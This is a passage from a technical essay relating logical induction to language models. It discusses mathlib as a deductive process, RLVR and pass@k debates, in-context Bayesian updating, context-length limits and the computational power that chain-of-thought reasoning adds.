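These changes may still matter to a network. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) tested the model Goedel-Prover-V2-32B with two versions of mathlib. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 90% of miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in Lean, using the older version and 80% using the newer one. A plausible cause is that the model had learned names and commands that no longer worked, although the theorems were all still true. A network trained on a library learns how to write proofs as well as which statements hold, and what it learns about writing proofs can go out of date.

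A deductive process must also be computable. Any finite history is computable, because a program can contain the whole list. But nobody has a program that predicts everything contributors will ever do, so we have to assume that one exists.

The biggest gap is completeness. The convergence and coherence theorems need a process that eventually rules out every world inconsistent with the axioms, whereas mathlib's contributors add what interests them or what they need. *MathlibLemma* (2026) collected lemmas that had no existing proofs and had models try to prove them. People then proved 107 of a sample of 138 that the models had failed to prove. The library evidently lacks many statements that mathematicians could prove. Logical inductors still exist for an incomplete deductive process, but some bets then never pay out.

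### Predicting theorems before they arrive

A good reasoner should outpace the database. Garrabrant and colleagues make this precise in a theorem they call Provability Induction. Take any sequence of theorems $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ that a program can write out in polynomial time. Then a logical inductor's probabilities satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \to 1,$$

however long the proofs take to appear. For example, $\phi_n$ might state that a certain slow program outputs 0 on input $n$, where the program in fact outputs 0 on every input. For large $n$, the inductor is nearly sure of $\phi_n$ by day $n$, even if the program would need a million days to finish. If the price kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect at least 10 cents and repeat, never holding more than one unproven share at a time.

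The natural way to test a network is on theorems that entered the library after its training cutoff. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021) is an early example. In the five weeks after its last data extraction, mathlib gained 2,807 theorems, or about 80 a day. The best model proved 1,043 of them (37.1%). A baseline that tried only one command, which succeeds when the two sides of an equation are the same by definition, proved 328.

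The model proved 94% of those 328 easy lemmas and about 30% of the rest. The easy lemmas are the closest match to the sequences in Provability Induction, because people who introduce a new definition tend to add them in a predictable pattern. The theorem does not cover the others, because no fast program lists next month's contributions. The 2021 paper attributes the model's weaker performance on the new theorems to definitions and concepts that were not in its training data.

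Those percentages are now only of historical interest, but the test has become harder to run cleanly. *miniCTX* (2024) notes that nearly all modern language models train on public code from GitHub, where mathlib has been available since 2017. The original miniF2F repository contains full solutions to 72 of its 244 test problems, and other public Lean collections solve 12 more, so a model may have read the answers to about a third of the test. The aim was to predict $D_n$, but a model that recalls a proof from its training data has looked it up.

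Researchers have tried several remedies:

- miniCTX uses only theorems created after a fixed date.
- *RLMEval* (2025) takes 613 theorems from six Lean research projects, with plans to add newer projects as the old ones find their way into training data.
- *AIProver* (2026) asks models to translate theorems from Mizar, a different proof system, because those theorems have no Lean version online to memorise.

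*LeanDojo* (2023) separated its training and test theorems by content instead of date. When the test proofs needed premises that no training proof had used, every method did substantially worse than on a random split.

All of these tests require a proof or a formal statement, but a belief state contains neither. A network could assign 95% probability to a theorem that will be proved next month without knowing how to prove it, and this would count as success under the logical induction criterion.

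### False, repeated and contradictory text

Mathlib is a tiny part of a language model's training data, and most of the rest is not mathematics. That alone is not an obstacle. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their framework works for any basic events that can be true or false, such as the bits of a webcam image. But ordinary text is also repetitive and contains falsehoods, and its authors disagree.

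Repeated sentences in the training data are consistent with the definition of a deductive process, because a set contains each sentence only once and $D_n \subseteq D_{n+1}$ allows a day on which nothing new arrives. But a thousand copies of a sentence usually move a network's probabilities further than one copy does. Frequency therefore acts as evidence in training, while a deductive process does not record it.

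A deductive process can contain false sentences and still meet the bare definition, which requires only a computable, nested sequence of finite sets of sentences. But a false sentence breaks the connection with a theory, because the process is supposed to rule out *only* the worlds inconsistent with the axioms. If "1+1=3" enters the process on day 10, worlds in which it is false are no longer used to value traders' holdings. A trader who buys the sentence at 50 cents then has a guaranteed profit, so the criterion requires the reasoner to believe it.

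Contradictions do more damage. Suppose one author asserts $\phi$, another denies it, and both sentences are in the process by day $m$. No world can make both true while treating "not" correctly, so $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ is empty on day $m$ and every later day. The set of plausible net worths therefore gains no new members from then on. Before day $m$, a trader makes only finitely many trades, so its plausible net worth has a maximum. The set is therefore bounded above, and no trader exploits any market. The published definition of exploitation thus implies that every market, even one that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, is a logical inductor relative to a contradictory process.

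One way to prevent this is to attach each claim to its source, since "Author A writes that $\phi$" and "Author B writes that not $\phi$" can both be true. Training on text rewards something close to this, because the network has to predict what each author would write. But this gives the reasoner facts about authors, and it still has to decide whether $\phi$ is true. The other way is to admit only claims that a reliable checker has accepted, as mathlib does.

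### Whether a network draws the consequences

Even if the training text is clean, it isn't obvious that a network uses it to learn what else follows, as a logical inductor does.

Berglund and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known evidence against this. They trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that the models could not answer questions that started from B. They called this the reversal curse and also found it in questions about real people. GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of the reverse questions, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

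A logical inductor can also miss reversals for a while, but not forever. If a program can quickly list theorems of the form $a_n = b_n$, it can list the reversed equations $b_n = a_n$ just as quickly, and Provability Induction applies to both lists. A network that kept failing on new pairs by a fixed margin would lose money to a trader who only reversed equations.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024) reported a more encouraging result in *Connecting the Dots*. They trained a model on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris, although no training document contained this information. They found such inferences unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns. Both experiments used models that are now old, so neither shows how often a current model makes such inferences.

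The outcome may depend on where the network's facts are located. *Toward Mechanistic Explanation of Deductive Reasoning in Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2025) puts them in the prompt. The task gives five rules such as "A implies B" and asks whether a sixth follows from them. A network with only 144,384 parameters was trained on 3,072 examples and learned to write out the chain of rules before answering. It was right on essentially all new cases, drawn from about 469 billion possible ones, though some training runs failed.

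Maltoni and Ferrara also found that, to continue from B, one part of the network searches the prompt for a rule that begins with B, and another copies the letter that follows. If the network had learned "B implies C" during training and the prompt did not mention it, this mechanism would not find the rule. Larger networks can recall stored facts in other ways, for instance by writing them down first, but learning two premises at different times is not the same as having them together in the prompt.

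### Proofs that the network writes itself

So far people have supplied all the theorems. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the network attempts problems, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. When the checker is Lean, every success is a new verified proof, so the network adds to the stock of theorems it learns from.

The definition of a deductive process allows training data to serve as the growing stock of theorems. The sequence only has to be computable, and the training program computes both the network and the list of accepted proofs. Such a process may never be complete, because a theorem enters the stock only if the network proves it.

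The most common algorithm, GRPO, shows why this is a real restriction. For each theorem, the network writes a group of attempts with rewards $r_i$ of 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. Attempt $i$ then gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If one attempt out of four succeeds, it gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. Training then makes the successful proof more likely and the failed attempts less likely. If all the attempts fail, every weight is zero and the network learns nothing. If the network can prove a theorem only once in a thousand attempts, a group of 32 attempts contains a success only about 3% of the time.

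Developers therefore tend to pick theorems that the network can already prove sometimes. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) trained on statements for which between 2 and 16 of 32 attempts succeeded. Fine-grained rewards might help with harder statements. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that Sun and colleagues used them, where possible, to get models to learn problems they initially never solved. Lean can provide such rewards by checking individual proof steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) added them to the training of a model with 7 billion parameters, but its score on miniF2F rose only from 55.9% to 57.1%.

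### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a network to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The usual evidence is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

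Suppose a test has two problems. Before RLVR, the network solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed | pass@k before RLVR | pass@k after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across several model families and in mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva collection, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256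 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a network more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. They found that distillation, in which a network trains on solutions written by a stronger model, does expand the range of solutions it can produce.

One objection is that a model making hundreds of attempts at a numerical problem may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and reports that by that measure RLVR helps at every value of $k$. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it got right, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them.

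Lean removes this difficulty because a model can't produce a valid proof just by guessing the right number. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO and tested it on 200 held-out theorems. The trained model did considerably better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with several hundred. Lucky guesses therefore cannot fully explain why the original model does better when given many attempts.

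He and colleagues traced the problem to the training algorithm, GRPO, which usually raised the probability of valid proofs that were already likely and almost never raised that of the rarest ones, which matter most when many attempts are allowed. They changed the reward so that rare valid proofs earned more. In one pass over 9,600 training theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the model solved 7,707 without further training, 7,860 with standard GRPO, and 8,065 with their best version. This suggests that the loss of rare solutions is at least partly a fault of standard GRPO that a better method can correct.

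A network can also become able to solve new problems while its average falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses come from problems where correct solutions exist but are not the network's most common response, so training can settle on a wrong one.

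Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from a network's internal activity at 13 checkpoints. The classifiers did about equally well at all of them. This favours the view that RLVR adds no new understanding, although the evidence comes from only one billion-parameter model.

The most convincing attempt to reconcile the two sides is *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025). They trained small networks from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each network had read. The first stage of training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. RLVR improved pass@1 on these problems but never pass@128. When they applied RLVR to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the network could solve only occasionally,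 pass@128 rose by as much as 42% on harder problems. Both sides may therefore be right about different problems.

Zhang and colleagues also found that RLVR could transfer a skill to a new kind of story problem when that kind made up 1% of the earlier training text, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. The network's own proofs add to the stock of theorems, but its earlier training text still limits how much they can add.

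The two measures in this dispute, coverage and reliability, correspond to different parts of logical induction. The stock of theorems depends on coverage, because one valid proof in 256 attempts is enough for Lean to accept the theorem. The belief state depends on reliability, because if we read a network's beliefs by sampling its answers, the probability it assigns to the correct answer is its success rate on one attempt. RLVR can therefore improve a network's beliefs even if it adds no new abilities, and a base model that makes many attempts may still be the better source of new theorems.

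### What more data can settle

The amount of training data seen works well in place of the day number for one purpose, marking when each theorem becomes available. The network's beliefs change only through the training steps that accompany the data. More data, like more training steps, doesn't give the network more time to think about a question, and it doesn't limit how long traders may compute.

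More training text helps a model determine a digit of pi only if someone else has already computed it. The model could learn the 87,653rd digit this way, but not the $10^{100}$th.

The choice of deductive process also affects whether a network loses money by staying ignorant. Under the canonical process, a network that stays at 10% on the 87,653rd digit eventually does. Mathlib may never contain a proof of that digit, because its contributors have little reason to add one, even though an ordinary laptop can compute the digit in about a second. Bets on it would then never pay out, just like bets on an unprovable sentence. The network could stay at 10% indefinitely, and no one could exploit it through that sentence alone.

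## Context length as the measure of time

A network can also receive new facts through its prompt, with no training at all. Suppose its parameters stay frozen, and the prompt on day $n$ lists the first $n$ established facts, $f_1$ to $f_n$, followed by the question. With a fixed reading rule $q$, the belief state of day $n$ is

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi) = q(\phi \mid f_1, f_2, \dots, f_n).$$

Measuring time by context length has two advantages over counting training steps or data. The facts appear together in the prompt, which is where Maltoni and Ferrara's small network could chain them together. The computation behind each answer also grows with the length of the prompt. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, compares each token with every earlier one, so each attention layer makes about 500,000 comparisons for a 1,000-token prompt and about 2 million for a 2,000-token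 prompt. However, the number of layers and the longest chain of steps that depend on one another stay the same.

The proposal counts only text that comes from outside the model, because that text is evidence, like the day's new theorems. Text that the model writes for itself is working memory, so it is part of thinking time.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt while its parameters stay the same. A popular explanation treats it as approximate Bayesian updating. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share.

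Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, set out the reasoning for a network whose training sequences arise in two steps. A program first draws a hidden task $\theta$, such as the bias of a coin, from a prior distribution, and then draws observations $y_1, y_2, \dots$ given that task. The network never sees $\theta$. But the usual training loss rewards accurate probabilities, and here the accurate probability for the next observation is the Bayesian answer:

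$$p(y_{n+1} \mid y_{1:n}) = \int p(y_{n+1} \mid \theta, y_{1:n})\, p(\theta \mid y_{1:n})\, d\theta .$$

If every bias is equally likely at the start, and $h$ of the first $n$ flips were heads, the probability that the next flip is heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. After 5 heads and 27 tails, that is 6/34, or about 0.18. Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of coin flips and had it continue this 32-flip sequence many times. The share of heads in each completed sequence gave one sample from the network's implicit distribution over the bias, and the samples closely matched the exact Bayesian distribution.

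Ordinary language models do less well. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly followed Bayesian updates and that most of the error came from poor starting beliefs. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, up to 100 coin flips. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often moved too little and larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. The smaller models could also give noticeably different predictions when the same flips arrived in one prompt instead of turn by turn.

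### Why a theorem is not news to a Bayesian

A coin flip gives any reasoner new information. A theorem gives an ideal Bayesian none. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that Yitang Zhang's bound on the gap between primes tempted them to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture. Write $Z$ for Zhang's theorem, that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, and $T$ for the conjecture that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. Since $T$ implies $Z$, Bayes' rule gives

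$$P(T \mid Z) = \frac{P(T \wedge Z)}{P(Z)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(Z)} .$$

A mathematician who gave $Z$ a probability of 0.6 and $T$ a probability of 0.54 before the proof would give $T$ 0.9 after it. But $Z$ is a theorem, so a logically omniscient reasoner would have given it probability 1 from the start. This reasoner would be dividing by 1, so a prompt full of theorems would not change its beliefs.

A language model is Bayesian about text, and whether a sentence appears in a text is an ordinary empirical question, but the Bayesian account still fails as a theory of mathematical learning. The account's ideal predictor has unlimited capacity and data. If every training document that mentions some digit of pi gives it correctly, the predictor is certain of the digit before anyone puts a proof in the prompt. If some documents contain mistakes, the prompt helps it judge whether the prompt's author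 is reliable. Either way, it doesn't work out a consequence it had missed.

So when a real network solves a problem only after reading a useful lemma, the lemma helps only because the network falls short of the ideal. The Bayesian account may describe well how networks learn about coins and authors, but it leaves out the kind of learning that logical induction is about.

### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, challenged the account even for coins. They tested the *martingale property*, which requires that for every $k \ge 1$

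$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n}).$$

Given the data so far, the next observation and any later one have the same distribution. Bayesian prediction must have this property when the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every reordering is equally probable. Swapping the next observation with a later one then doesn't change the probability of the data.

A Bayesian who starts with all coin biases equally likely and then sees one head and two tails gives heads a probability of 0.40. Another head would raise this to 0.50, and another tail would lower it to 0.33. The average of these, weighted by the Bayesian's own probabilities, is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.33, or 0.40 again. If a tail lowered the probability to 0.25 instead, the average would be 0.35, and the reasoner could change its mind just by imagining more flips. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

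Falck and colleagues gave several models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, 50 flips of a coin that came up heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. Each model then repeatedly generated either 25 or 100 further flips, and the researchers compared the drift in these sequences with the range expected from a Bayesian reasoner. Over 25 flips, most models stayed within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, the models fell outside it more often. In a test with 100 normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test with patient records written in words. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

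The longer sequences are weaker evidence than they look, for a reason Falck and colleagues give. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100, so a good approximation to Bayesian updating could still fail the longer test.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a related property of logical inductors in their No Expected Net Update theorem. As $n$ grows, the inductor's price for the $n$th sentence in an efficiently generated list gets closer and closer to its forecast of that sentence's price on a chosen later day. Predictable drift would therefore be a fault in a logical inductor too. But the theorem concerns what the inductor expects to believe after more proofs and more thought, and imagined coin flips don't adequately replace either.

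Later work has softened the conclusion without overturning it. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that reordering the examples changes a model's predictions, which rules out exact Bayesian prediction, and ask how much this costs. After 256 coin flips, predictions from Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters lost only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per flip against the Bayesian answer. (They had mixed in 1% of a uniform distribution to avoid extreme probabilities.)

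That is a small error for a forecaster, but a bettor could make a lot of money from it. If the loss stayed at 0.011 bits per flip for 1,000 flips, it would add up to 11 bits. By the relation between loss and wealth described earlier, a bettor using the Bayesian probabilities would then typically multiply her stake by $2^{11}$, or about 2,000.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift largely disappeared when they first put five separately sampled answers into the prompt. They note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. In 2025, *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*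 had found no consistent evidence of coherent prediction in practice, and that still seems right for the exact martingale property.

### Facts that remain in the prompt but stop helping

In a deductive process, a theorem from day 1 is as available on day 1,000 as on day 2. A prompt that only grows also keeps all its facts, but a network may get worse at using them as the prompt gets longer.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested a model's ability to find a fact separately from its ability to use it. They inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question in short problems. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word in prompts of 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them was 24.2 points lower than in short prompts.

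Irrelevant essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space, but accuracy still fell. Finally, they masked the filler so that the network could not attend to it, and the only change was the distance between the information and the question. The table gives percent accuracy on adding three numbers from a list of 50 and on grade-school word problems.

| Model and task | No filler | 7,500 masked tokens | 15,000 | 30,000 |
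|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 97.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama, word problems | 86.1 | 82.8 | 81.8 | 66.5 |
| Mistral, sums | 66.0 | 55.0 | 47.0 | 32.0 |
| Mistral, word problems | 64.5 | 59.7 | 56.3 | 49.4 |

Adding blank filler to the context is like adding days on which the deductive process outputs no new theorems. A logical inductor keeps its earlier theorems through such days and gains time to compute, but these networks performed worse when filler was added.

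The larger commercial models did better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the word problems and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2, and both added the numbers perfectly at every length. The weaker models could still recover the facts. When Mistral copied out the relevant information and answered from the copy alone, its accuracy on word problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. All of these models are now old, and current ones may lose little at such lengths.

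### Day W+1

A better model would still have a finite context window. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes a language model with a window of $L$ tokens as a Markov chain of order $L$, meaning that its next-token probabilities depend only on the last $L$ tokens.

Suppose that $W$ facts fit into the window together with the question. Up to day $W$, each prompt contains all the facts in the previous one. On day $W+1$, the facts no longer all fit. If the user drops the oldest, the prompt contains $f_2$ to $f_{W+1}$, and the sets of facts are no longer nested. A network that gave $\phi$ a probability of 0.95 because of $f_1$ may go back to 0.50. The deductive process still contains $f_1$, so a trader that still uses it can buy $\phi$ for 0.50.

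The user could instead stop adding facts, but then the network's beliefs would stay as they were on day $W$. A larger window only postpones the problem. If a formal theorem takes 50 tokens, a window of 128,000 tokens holds at most 2,560 theorems. At the rate of 80 new theorems a day that mathlib reached in the 2021 test, that window would fill up in 32 days, and one ten times larger would fill up in less than a year.

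A cleverer policy would keep only the most useful theorems, or even just the axioms, from which all the others follow. An ideal Bayesian would lose nothing by this, but a limited reasoner would have to redo the discarded proofs whenever a question required them. Whatever the policy, the network can receive only finitely many different prompts, which matters for any criterion that concerns infinitely many days.

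### Earlier digits of pi

Suppose the prompt contains the first $n$ decimal digits of pi, including $k$ sevens, and the question is whether the next digit is a 7. A Bayesian who treats the digits like rolls of a ten-sided die, with all possible biases equally likely at first, gives this a probability of $(k+1)/(n+10)$.

| Decimal digits in the prompt | Sevens among them | Probability that the next digit is a 7 |
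|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 8 | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 95 | 9.5% |

More digits bring the estimate back to about 10%, which matches a logical inductor's. A network that learns frequencies from its prompt could also reach this estimate. But this Bayesian has learned only that the digits are about equally common, and it never moves from 10% to certainty by calculating the digit.

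A window of 128,000 tokens could hold all 87,652 digits of pi that precede the 87,653rd, even at one token each. Those digits determine pi very precisely, and a calculation of the next digit could start from them. But the network would have to do arithmetic on numbers with tens of thousands of digits in a single forward pass, and nothing in the experiments above suggests that it could.

If someone else computes the digit and adds it to the prompt, the network only has to copy it. The probability it assigns to any given value then moves close to 0 or 1, but can return to 10% once newer facts push the digit out of the context window. No context window will ever hold all the digits before the $10^{100}$th.

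## Reasoning tokens and inference compute as the measure of time

A frozen network can also work on a question by writing to itself. Let $r_1, r_2, \dots$ be the reasoning tokens that it writes about a sentence $\phi$. After $n$ of them, software stops the reasoning, adds a fixed request for an answer and reads off the probability:

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi) = q(\phi \mid r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n).$$

The network's credence on day $n$ is then its credence after $n$ tokens. A fixed random seed makes this sequence of credences computable. If the network finishes early, its last credence carries over to all later days.

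Reasoning tokens are the closest match so far to thinking time in logical induction. More training doesn't change the computation per answer, and outside prompts add new facts, but reasoning tokens add only computation. The canonical deductive process also measures proofs by length, so a network with $n$ tokens has room to write out a proof of any theorem in $D_n$, although finding that proof is much harder. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are $50^n$ strings of $n$ characters. The deductive process checks them all, while the network has to come up with the right one.

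Unlike a logical inductor, which sets the prices of all sentences together, the network reasons about each sentence separately. Its reasoning about $\phi$ is no longer in the context when it evaluates "not $\phi$", so the two probabilities may not add up to 1, no matter how many tokens it generates.

### What one forward pass can compute

A longer prompt makes a transformer do more computation but not more sequential steps. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, so a network with 80 layers does 80 rounds of computation whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand.

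Complexity theorists describe this kind of limit with circuits. A circuit is a collection of gates, each of which computes a 0 or a 1 from the input or from the outputs of earlier gates. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits can solve with gates that compute "and", "or", "not" or a majority vote. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and the longest path through the circuit may not grow at all. Many gates can therefore work in parallel, but the number of sequential steps stays the same however long the input is.

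According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. This excludes some simple-sounding problems, such as deciding whether a map of one-way streets contains a route from A to B, or what follows from a list of rules like "if A and B, then C" (Horn clauses). A conventional program solves either problem quickly, but in many sequential steps.

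These limits depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists accept but nobody has proved. They also concern questions of unlimited length, so a network with enough layers might still answer every question of up to 1,000 tokens correctly.

### What reasoning tokens add

Reasoning tokens let the output of one forward pass become the input of the next. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much computational power this adds depends on how fast the number of reasoning tokens grows with the length of the question. The table ignores constant factors.

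| Growth in reasoning tokens | For a question of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| Logarithmic | about 10 | At most the problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| Linear | about 1,000 | Run any finite automaton |
| Quadratic | about 1 million | Find out whether a one-way route exists |
| Polynomial | any fixed power of 1,000 | Exactly the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time |

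A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens helps.

Their proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves a head along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each reasoning token records what the machine wrote in one step and which way it moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the network adds up the earlier moves to get the head's position, looks for the most recent step at that position and reads the symbol written there.

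The lookup is difficult because attention computes averages, not sums. Position 3 appears as 3/10 after ten steps and as 3/20 after twenty, so the two records don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by having the network also store 1/10 or 1/20. The pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05) point in the same direction, so they become identical when the network's normalisation step rescales them to a standard length.

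With this method, a transformer can simulate $t$ Turing machine steps using $t$ reasoning tokens. Conversely, if a transformer reads $m$ tokens and writes $t$ more, a Turing machine can simulate it in roughly $t^2 + m^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result using circuits. In its model, $T$ reasoning tokens give a transformer the power of about $T+1$ constant-depth circuits wired together. But the network can change and widen with the length of the question, so the result does not describe one fixed network.

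Could the benefit of more tokens run out at some point? Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that it does not. If $r(m)$ is the number of tokens allowed for a question of length $m$, and $r(m)$ is at least $m$ and reasonably well behaved, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$

$$\mathsf{CoT}(r(m)) \subsetneq \mathsf{CoT}\big(r(m)^{1+\varepsilon}\big),$$

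where $\mathsf{CoT}$ stands for the set of problems that transformers can solve with that many tokens, up to a constant factor. Even going from $r(m)$ to $r(m)^{1.01}$ makes new problems solvable.

Translating transformers into Turing machines and back already gave an easy proof that raising the allowance from $r$ to $r^9$ helps. To prove that a small increase also helps, Le and colleagues assume that going from $r$ to $r^{1+\varepsilon}$ adds nothing, then pad every question with meaningless symbols. Because the allowance depends on the length of the question, padding extends the assumption to larger allowances. Repeating this step eventually implies that going from $r$ to $r^9$ adds nothing either, which contradicts the earlier result.

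All these theorems describe idealised transformers. Their numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text, their attention divides its weight exactly evenly among the best-matching tokens, and their context window has no limit. The proofs show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never produce them.

### Why a day has to be longer than a token

The imitation results cause a problem for defining day $n$ as the credence after $n$ tokens. The derivation below uses the published definitions and theorems.

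If an idealised network with unlimited context gets $n^k$ reasoning tokens on day $n$, for some fixed $k$, then an ordinary program or a trader can compute the network's day-$n$ price for a sentence in polynomial time.

One target is the self-referential sentence from earlier, now dated. Let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "on day $n$, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". The trader runs its own copy of the network to find the price $p$ before it places an order. If $p$ is below 50 cents, the sentence is true, so the trader buys a share and gains $1-p$. Otherwise the sentence is false, so the trader sells a share and gains $p$. It then waits until the deductive process has settled $\chi_n$ before it bets again. It can repeat this forever, risking at most 50 cents at a time and gaining at least 50 cents on every bet.

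The rule that orders must change continuously with prices does not stop this trader, because the trader works out a fixed order beforehand. The network therefore fails the criterion, as does every other belief sequence that a polynomial-time program can compute. A logical inductor does not fail in this way because its prices take too long for such a trader to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its price for $\chi_n$ approaches 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 50 cents the price will land on.

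Making each day longer removes the objection. If the network gets $2^n$ tokens on day $n$, it has about a thousand on day 10, a million on day 20 and a billion on day 30, so a trader with only polynomial time can no longer run the network to the end. This doesn't show that the network satisfies the criterion, but it suggests that if reasoning tokens measure deductive time, each day should double the number of tokens rather than add one.

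### Serial tokens, parallel samples, filler and loops

Inference compute includes much more than one long chain of reasoning, and equal amounts of it can allow very different amounts of deduction. Suppose a network has 80 layers and the user can run about 10,000 forward passes. The table shows the number of layers in the longest chain where each layer depends on the one before. The total amounts of compute are only roughly comparable.

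| Use of the computation | Layers in a row |
|---|---|
| One chain of 10,000 reasoning tokens | about 800,000 |
| 100 separate chains of 100 tokens, then a vote | about 8,000 |
| 10,000 filler tokens, then an answer | 80 |
| All layers repeated 10,000 times before the answer | 800,000 |

*Parallel samples* are separate attempts at the same question, as in the pass@k tests, so no attempt can build on another. If each attempt has a fixed length, even a majority vote among many of them stays in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ once the random seeds are fixed, because the vote adds only one gate. This also follows from the definitions.

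*Filler tokens* are tokens with no content, such as a row of dots. They give the network more positions to compute with, which may help in practice. But because every dot is fixed in advance, the network can process them all in one parallel pass, and a polynomial number of dots leaves it in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Filler tokens are therefore a poor measure of deductive time, even though they use computation like other tokens.

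A network with *repeated layers* runs its internal activity through the same layers more than once before it writes anything. This adds sequential steps, as reasoning tokens do, but each step can pass a list of numbers to the next instead of a single word.

To measure deductive time, we therefore need to know how much of the work depended on earlier work, not just how many tokens or arithmetic operations it took.

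### Deduction without written reasoning

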